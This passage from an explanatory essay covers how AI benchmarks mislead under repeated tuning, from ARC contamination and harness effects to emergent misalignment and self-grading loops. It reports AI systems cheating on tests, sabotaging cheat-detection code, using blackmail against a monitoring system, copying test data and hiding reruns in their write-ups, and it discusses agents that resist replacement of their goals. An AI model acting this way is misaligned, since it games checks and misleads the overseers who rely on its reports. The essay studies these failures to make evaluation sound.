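ARC is designed to avoid these problems by testing how well a system learns something new. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and can touch. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a further aim, that test puzzles differ from anything in the training data. The organisers keep the final test puzzles private.

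This design makes memorising individual puzzles useless, but a developer can still prepare a model for the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model can generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, the model will have practised something close to each of them. The foundation, which runs the benchmark, believes this has happened with the benchmark's first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

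The ARC Prize Foundation's main example of possible training on ARC puzzles is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, while people see the same grids in colour. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers depended on it. The public puzzles are also on the web so that people can learn from them.

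Psychologists value abstract puzzles because, in people, a high score predicts competence at many other things. Small specialised networks can solve some of these puzzles without having any other ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 weights that starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Another network, with 7 million weights, solves 45% of that version and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Neither network can write a sentence or multiply two numbers.

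The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% with a model of four billion weights. The model trained on many artificial puzzles and then adjusted its weights again for each test puzzle, much as SEAL did for its eight hand-picked puzzles. Scores have also risen without changes to the weights. The company Poetiq wrote a program that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its solutions, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

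#### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores low. At its release, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference lies in the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort were:

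| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, even though its weights were the same in both cases.

OpenAI had already found the effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without those settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%, because finishing a game is easier than finishing it efficiently.

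When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only the lower figure came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which acknowledges that TNW had also published the comparison without saying so. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in under two months. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure in its claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

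Both harnesses have reasonable arguments behind them. ARC Prize wants one simple interface for every company's models and thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to cope with it. OpenAI replies that a test should match the way people use the model, and that discarding the model's reasoning after every move is an odd way to measure learning. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It calls Astra's performance a major advance but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

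The two columns are useful together for someone tuning weights. An edit that taught a model to take better notes could raise its Standard score by 30 points and barely change its Provider Adapter score. The model would be better at taking notes, but anyone who saw only the Standard score could easily mistake this for a gain in the ability to learn.

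## What the edits change that the test does not measure

An edit that raises a model's mathematics score may also change how well the model translates, how often it makes things up, or whether it refuses a dangerous request. A loop that tests only mathematics doesn't measure these effects, so it can't reject an edit for causing them.

### Why one edit changes many abilities

A language model uses the same weights to process proofs and poems, so the edit that improved the 27-billion-weight model's mathematics by making old material fade faster also makes it fade faster in conversations and stories.

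Let M be the score and U a property that nobody measures, such as honesty, in some convenient unit. If Δ is a small change to the weights, then

change in M ≈ ∇M · Δ

change in U ≈ ∇U · Δ

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular but slightly opposed. A step of length 0.05 along ∇M raises M by 0.05 and changes U by 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.005. After 100 such steps, M has risen by 5 and U has fallen by 0.5.

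A cosine of −0.1 is far larger in size than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 800 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00004 in size, and 100 steps would then change U by about 0.0002. For large side effects, the two abilities must therefore depend on some of the same internal features, as well as share weights. There is some evidence that they often do. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with the shifts on separate evaluation prompts.

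The calculation assumes that both gradients stay constant for all 100 steps, but in a real network they change as the weights change. Earlier training may have left U near a peak, in which case it falls away on every side. A better approximation adds the curvature c along the path:

change in U ≈ ∇U · Δ + ½ · c · |Δ|²

The 100 steps cover a distance of 5, so with c = −0.1 the extra loss is ½ × 0.1 × 25 = 1.25 and the total loss is 1.75. After the first ten steps, U has fallen by only about 0.06, so an early check would probably miss the problem. If the two gradients were exactly at right angles, U would still fall by 1.25. The gradients can also turn in a helpful direction. A direct edit may be one large jump for which neither formula is accurate.

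Side effects can be good too, particularly when an edit removes a fault that affected everything. In Fan and colleagues' work, for example, the model repaired a damaged copy of itself, and the repair helped with images as well as text.

### Damage from direct weight edits

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built side effects into the scoring of a benchmark for models that edit weights. It has 42 tasks, on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. In 13 of them the editor has to repair a fault, such as a small language model's habit of repeating itself. The other tasks include reading what a network does from its weights, writing a network from scratch and compressing one. The score for a task is

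gain × e^(−2.23 D) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × compute)

For a repair, the gain is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement thought possible. D is the drop in scores on tests of other abilities, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, and it can't go below zero. Edit size and compute are measured as shares of the task's allowance for each. An edit that exceeds the limit on the number of changed weights or on the rank of the change scores zero. If an edit achieves 60% of the improvement thought possible, lowers scores on the other tests by 10% and uses half of each allowance, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.43.

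On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.381, Claude Haiku 5.5 0.300 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.187. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571, but it skipped the four tasks about reasoning loops, on which the other models mostly scored zero. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the editors largely failed to make targeted repairs without harming other abilities.

The published scores don't show how much harm the edits did. On a single task, a score of 0.40 could come from a perfect repair that lowered scores on the other tests by 41%, or from a repair that achieved 40% of the gain and harmed nothing. A run also scores zero if it produces no valid edit or if an automatic audit suspects it of breaking the rules, and nobody had yet reviewed the suspected runs. *WeightBench* is therefore better evidence that clean repairs are difficult than of how much damage a typical edit does.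 Its rules also limit or forbid running the network, so its editors had far less feedback than a loop that tests every edit on hundreds of questions.

The editors were also poor at recognising impossible requests. Five tasks mix difficult edits with impossible ones, which would require knowledge the network never had, and the three Claude models did no better than random guessing on these tasks. An editor that can't tell the two apart may keep altering weights for an impossible gain and produce only side effects.

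Checks for side effects cover only the abilities that someone thought to include. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient* (2026), which had an undamaged copy of the model for comparison, describes its checks of preserved abilities as limited in length and coverage. A knowledge test like MMLU also reveals little about how a model behaves, since a model could keep all its knowledge and become more likely to deceive.

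### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The best-known example of such a change comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

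The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the same effect, although the assistant still wrote insecure code. The trait that spread in the first experiment was apparently something like a willingness to harm the user, rather than the habit of writing bad code. A test of programming ability would not measure this difference between the two models.

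#### Learning to cheat on tests

A tuning loop rewards scores, so a closer parallel is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025. They used either a prompt or training on artificial documents to inform a model of ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before any test can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where cheating worked.

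The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on tasks with tools.

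Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats but mostly doesn't develop the other misconduct. A likely reason is that cheating with permission doesn't conflict with what the developers want, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen a general tendency to defy them.

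#### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's model and training tasks are private, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with public ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misconduct varied a lot. When the models had to learn about the cheats from artificial documents, only the Olmo models learned to use them. Their results were:

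| Training run | Average over six misconduct tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% |

In the last column, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It then has a chance to fabricate a violation. This scenario contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first row, so the average doesn't describe misconduct in general. A 7B model given the same training without any opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so the effect of cheating is less certain for that model. When a further experiment combined the documents with the hints, the larger GPT-OSS model became significantly better behaved.

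Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that passing usually required cheating. Across five training runs, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combination of ten measures of misconduct. With inoculation prompts, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so they may not work for every model.

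In the main experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, the researchers tried to provide the same protection before reinforcement learning began by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. When asked about its beliefs, the model then approved of cheating, and it kept to this view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than every run without the documents. The belief tests suggested that the training had worked, but they did not predict how the model would respond to later training. Even before the reinforcement learning, the documents had made the model more likely to use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

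Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining text links cheating with other bad behaviour, and that they used too few documents to break the link. They did create a new link, using documents that said cheaters prefer to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave more answers that judged actions this way after it learned to cheat. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and a language model judged the misconduct in artificial scenarios.

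Other work also finds that cheating spreads to new tasks, though not always to new kinds of misconduct. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also cheated in domains absent from their training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned from harmless examples of cheating, then cheated in unfamiliar settings and in some cases misbehaved more broadly.

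These experiments all used gradient training on bad examples or on rewards that favoured cheating, not direct weight edits, so they are weak evidence about an edit that stops a model from looping on mathematics problems. A tuning process that compares final answers with a fixed key also gives the model little opportunity to cheat. The danger is greater when the test is a set of programming checks or a judge that the model can fool, because the process will tend to keep edits that make cheating more common.

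### Which systems would keep their goals

In these experiments people chose the training. A system that chooses its own modifications might protect its goals or replace them, depending on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this mathematically. Their agent acts in steps, and at each step it can also choose the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will use next. It tries to maximise

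u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where each u is the utility at one step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

One of their examples is a chess program with a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program expects an average utility of 0.5 per step if it keeps playing well and 0.1 if it stops caring about chess. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of each option from the next step on:

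| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its current goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | by its current goal, predicting how its behaviour will change | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal with a constant utility of 1, which gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that changing it would lead to bad chess later, as judged by its current goal.

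Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations it actually meets. The agent wouldn't adopt a policy that does worse by that function, because adopting it would have a lower value than keeping the old one. The same argument applies at each later step. Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to change their utility functions. The later theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

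An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistakes in it. If the utility is a test score that padding raises, a realistic agent will keep padding and will resist developers who try to replace the test. It may also stop itself from learning or exploring if either would lower its expected utility.

#### When the agent makes small mistakes

The theorem assumes an agent that plans perfectly and knows what each modification will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the result no longer holds for an agent whose choices can fall short of the best one by a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the loss in future value can be as large as

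min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 1.7 at step 50 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts the future, so a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for so little at the first step that accepting it can fall within the permitted error.

Other flaws don't build up in this way. If the agent plans perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, its loss never exceeds 0.2, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, not predictions. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it.

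Today's editing loops fit this theory only loosely. A fixed outer program scores each edited copy on the same test as the original, so an edit can't raise its score by changing the criterion, as it could in a hedonistic agent. But the program doesn't plan ahead, and the test score is the only goal it preserves.

### Changes that make learning harder

A self-modification can also damage a system's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call the conflict between raising present utility and staying able to learn the "utility-learning tension". They use a standard definition of learnability, under which a family of prediction rules is learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal rule with high probability, whatever the source of the examples.

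This depends on the family's capacity, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For rules that label a number as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial of degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the number of adjustable coefficients. With 100 randomly labeled examples, a polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce every label and still be right only half the time on new examples.

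Suppose a system can raise its own degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to existing examples, so each change can look like an improvement. If nothing limits the degree, no number of examples is enough to guarantee good results on new ones. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps such a guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because infinitely many families of rules, each with a finite VC dimension, can together have an infinite one.

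Their proposed safeguard has two conditions. A change must keep the system within a family of capacity K that someone fixed in advance, and it must lower the error on n validation examples by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε allows for luck. Apart from a constant factor,

ε = √( (K + log(1/δ)) / n )

where δ is the accepted chance that the allowance for luck is too small. With K = 10, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and a constant of 1, ε is 3.6 percentage points, so a change must improve the validation score by at least 7.2 points plus τ. If the guarantee holds, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ.

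The guarantee requires examples drawn independently from a source that never changes, and a learner that always finds the best-fitting rule in its family. The proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes that the system can always increase its capacity and that its utility directly rewards doing so. Without that reward, the system could still cross the boundary, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

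The theory therefore has little bearing on editing the weights of a network of fixed size. Each weight takes up a fixed number of bits, so such a network can compute only a finite number of functions, and no series of edits can make its capacity infinite. The safeguard's guarantee is also useless at the scale of Qwen3.5-0.8B. If K is about 800 million, roughly one for each of the model's weights, an ε of 3.6 points would require about 600 billion validation questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often generalise much better than such worst-case formulas predict. Their result is more relevant to systems that can add layers, memory or tools without limit.

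*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety. Correcting a system's behaviour is a form of teaching, so a system that has made itself harder to teach would be harder to correct, even if it behaves well today. This concern is strongest for systems that control how they learn. In the weight-editing loops described so far, developers can still fine-tune an edited model or restore the weights they saved before the edit, if they notice that something has gone wrong.

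## When the system grades or influences its own test

In the loop that Ling and colleagues built, a fixed program checks the answers against a key, and the model has no control over the test. Many useful tasks have no answer key, and having people grade every answer is slow, so developers have tried letting a model grade itself. They have also begun to give whole tuning projects to AI agents, which can run code, search the web and sometimes access the test.

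### A model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write answers and grade them. Each round works as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, now with instructions for grading, scores every answer.
3. The program pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and uses the pairs for preference training.
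4. The updated model does both jobs in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers during training. They argued that a judge trained on people's preferences may be no better than people, and that a separate judge usually stays frozen while the model it grades improves. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and they report that it had also become a better judge. But AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers, so some of the gain could reflect preferences that the two judges share.

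When the judge changes along with the answers, a higher score has two possible causes. Suppose a model and its edited version each grade both sets of answers out of ten:

| | Original as judge | Edited version as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original's answers | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Edited version's answers | 6.5 | 8.0 |

When each version in a loop grades only itself, the score rises from 6.0 to 8.0, but three quarters of that rise comes from later versions grading more leniently.

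Self-rewarding training avoids this error because it uses the scores only to rank answers to the same prompt within a round, so a judge that adds 1.5 points to every answer doesn't change the ranking. But if the judge adds 1.5 points only to long answers, they move up the ranking and the model learns to write longer answers. That model then becomes the next judge. Heilig found that GPT-5 favors literary nonsense, and a model with the same bias could train itself to write more of it.

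*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics, and instead has the model judge a solution step by step. A likely reason for the poor results is that a model that has learned a false rule of algebra will use it to solve a problem and then mark the solution correct.

### Training on the majority answer

When a question has a short final answer, a model can grade itself by taking a vote among its own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced, the model answers the same question many times and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the model can train on the test questions themselves.

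Suppose a model answers 18 in 60% of its attempts at a question and 12, the right answer, in the other 40%. A typical group of ten attempts contains six 18s and four 12s. If the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Under GRPO's formula, each 18 then has an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49 = 0.8 and each 12 has an advantage of −1.2. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more probable, and so more likely to win the next vote.

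How fast this goes depends on the settings. If each round doubles the odds of the winning answer, they go from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, then 6 to 1, and so on. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a related method in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the simplest version of that method, each round squares the odds. The probability of the wrong answer would then develop like this:

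| Round | Majority reward, odds doubled | Own-probability reward, odds squared |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 92% | 96% |
| 4 | 96% | 99.8% |

If the model had initially answered 12 in 60% of its attempts, the same numbers would describe its progress towards the right answer, because nothing in the training distinguishes the two cases.

Whether the method helps therefore depends on how often the most common answer is right. For example, a model might take a 100-question test and give its most common answer to each question 60% of the time. Where that answer is wrong, the right answer makes up the other 40%. If the most common answer is right on 70 questions, accuracy starts at 54% and climbs towards 70%. If it is right on only 30, accuracy starts at 46% and falls towards 30%. In both cases the model's agreement with itself rises from 60% to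 nearly 100%, so the two runs look equally successful if only the reward is tracked.

The most common answer doesn't need a strict majority to win the vote. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over seven other answers, 10% each, voting will still reward the right one. This works well when mistakes are scattered, but badly when a misunderstanding leads to the same wrong answer every time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority can reflect a systematic error on complex reasoning problems. Voting also discards anything useful in the attempts that reached other answers.

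More attempts per question don't necessarily help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model's most common answer is wrong from cases where a small sample happens to produce a different winner. In the example with 12 and 18, the wrong answer wins the vote about 79% of the time with 15 attempts and about 95% with 65. The larger sample makes it less likely that the right answer will win by chance and be rewarded.

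#### Reported gains and collapses

*TTRL* reports better results than the simple example would suggest. The trained model can be more accurate than the vote that supplied its rewards, and it does nearly as well as a model trained on the same test questions with the correct answers. It can beat the vote because it uses the same weights for every question, so reinforcing sound reasoning on one question can change which answer wins on another.

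Even so, that score comes from the questions the model trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones. A gain from voting also needs to be compared with the gain from training on random rewards, a control that Shao and colleagues recommend.

Later papers report more problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* cites work documenting failures and collapses, and says the field lacks a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable. *MS-TTRL* (2026) says the outcome depends heavily on that reliability and lists several attempted fixes, such as training only on questions where the model seems confident. That filter would drop the 60–40 question but keep one that the model gets wrong 95% of the time.

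The same paper studies questions with several valid solutions, where voting has another drawback. If one correct solution appears in 35% of attempts and another in 30%, the program rewards the first and treats the second as a mistake. This reward works against a trait like creativity, where the second idea has value because it differs from the first.

### Agents that tune other models

Unlike a model that votes on its own answers, an agent asked to improve a model's benchmark score often has access to the answer key, because many benchmarks are public.

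Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested how well agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. It chooses the data and the training method. The rules forbid training on the test data, changing the scoring software or submitting a different model. The researchers used four small base models and seven benchmarks, which gives 28 combinations. The best agent in their paper was Claude Opus 4.6:

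| | Function calling | School mathematics | Creative writing | Weighted average, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 1.7 | 45.0 | 7.2 | 18.1 |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 7.8 | 23.2 |
| Developers' own assistant versions | 85.0 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 51.1 |

(All figures are percentages. Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to another program.)

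The second row shows base models that were given a few examples in the prompt but no training. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and the examples fix much of that. Of the six benchmarks other than function calling, Opus 4.6 beat the prompted base models on only two, by less than three points each. Most of its real success was on function calling, a narrow, well-defined skill. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, raised one base model to 89% on function calling, while Google's own assistant version of that model scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google, unlike the agent, was building a general assistant.

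Newer agents do better. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version.

#### Broken rules and honest mistakes

Rank and colleagues had a language model audit each run's code and data, and gave any flagged run the base model's score. In the extended part of the evaluation, the audit flagged five agents a total of 23 times for contamination, meaning test questions or material derived from them had entered the training data. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Separately, an agent whose own training had failed submitted a ready-made assistant model.

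Some of these agents clearly knew they were copying test questions. They identified the material as such in code comments, and one agent disguised it. Other cases look more like mistakes. One public dataset has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly failed to notice. The same agent once acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data with a paid service, then did so more than four hours later. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. Whether or not the agent knew, the inflated score is useless as a measure of the trained model.

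Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules, since the top scorer also broke them most often. The evidence for a general trend is weak, because the second-place agent, which scored 21.6%, was the only one with no flags. They also warn that their auditor may have missed some violations and flagged some runs that broke no rules.

#### Anthropic's automated researchers

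In August 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents tried to train misbehaviour out of other models. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The score was the share of the safety gap closed, or the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. If a model starts at 40% on a safety benchmark, closing 85% of the gap takes it to 91%.

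The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and one run included more than 150 attempts. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules proposed methods that closed 20% on average. That comparison uses the benchmarks the methods were trained against, so it measures success at searching for a score as much as success at reducing deception. Checks outside the search provide better evidence. Anthropic reports that the best method also made a model safer in a separate audit based on long conversations and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and that the agents' methods preserved the models' other capabilities.

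Even rare cheating would matter in a search this long. If, say, 2% of attempts involved cheating, independently of one another, 150 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. A search that keeps the highest score would tend to pick it.

### Luck that an agent reports as progress

An agent can also inflate a score without touching the test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way of post-training a model. The benchmark for success was a method that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the method or had internet access.

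Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier techniques. When Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents had reported more than that. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and let chance produce a better result. This is the best-of-many effect, with the agent doing the selecting. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the records show that both agents recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Epoch excluded the resulting gains. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking but leave open whether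 the agents meant to cheat, were confused or were behaving incoherently.

The write-ups also presented old ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human method in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it and didn't mention where the idea came from. A reader who relied on the agents' reports would have overestimated how much the methods helped and how original they were.

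Nobody has alleged misconduct in a comparable case, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested six agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from an already highly optimised entry and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. In Epoch's case, by contrast, the agents knew the reruns added nothing and still counted the result.

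### What cheating does to a measurement

Sometimes an evaluator can see the cheating and still not know how good the model is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

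| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

For example, suppose that on ten very long tasks a model succeeds honestly on three, cheats on four and fails on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the four tasks are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks would be beyond the horizon under the first method, short of it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

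Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it had worked honestly, which nobody observed. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Leaving them out assumes that the disputed tasks resemble the rest. METR also found that leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

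METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also notes that how tasks and prompts are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, the safety document it published with the model, that Sol sometimes cheats. OpenAI also gave METR information about internal incidents and had the right to review METR's evaluation before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

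METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, because a developer that catches this much would probably catch something worse. It would worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. A tuning loop that rejects every edit its monitor flags could produce that result without anyone intending it. Suppose 4% of edits lead to open cheating and 1% to hidden cheating, and the monitor catches 90% of the open kind and 10% of the hidden kind. Rejecting the flagged edits reduces those that cause cheating from 5% of the total to about 1.3%, but the hidden kind grows from a fifth of the cheating to more than two thirds.

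## How to design an evaluation that holds up under repeated tuning

A test score can mislead for several reasons, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others. An evaluation therefore needs a separate safeguard against each.

### Enough questions to rule out luck

Before tuning starts, someone has to decide how small a gain is worth detecting. For a paired test, the number of questions is then

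n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / δ²

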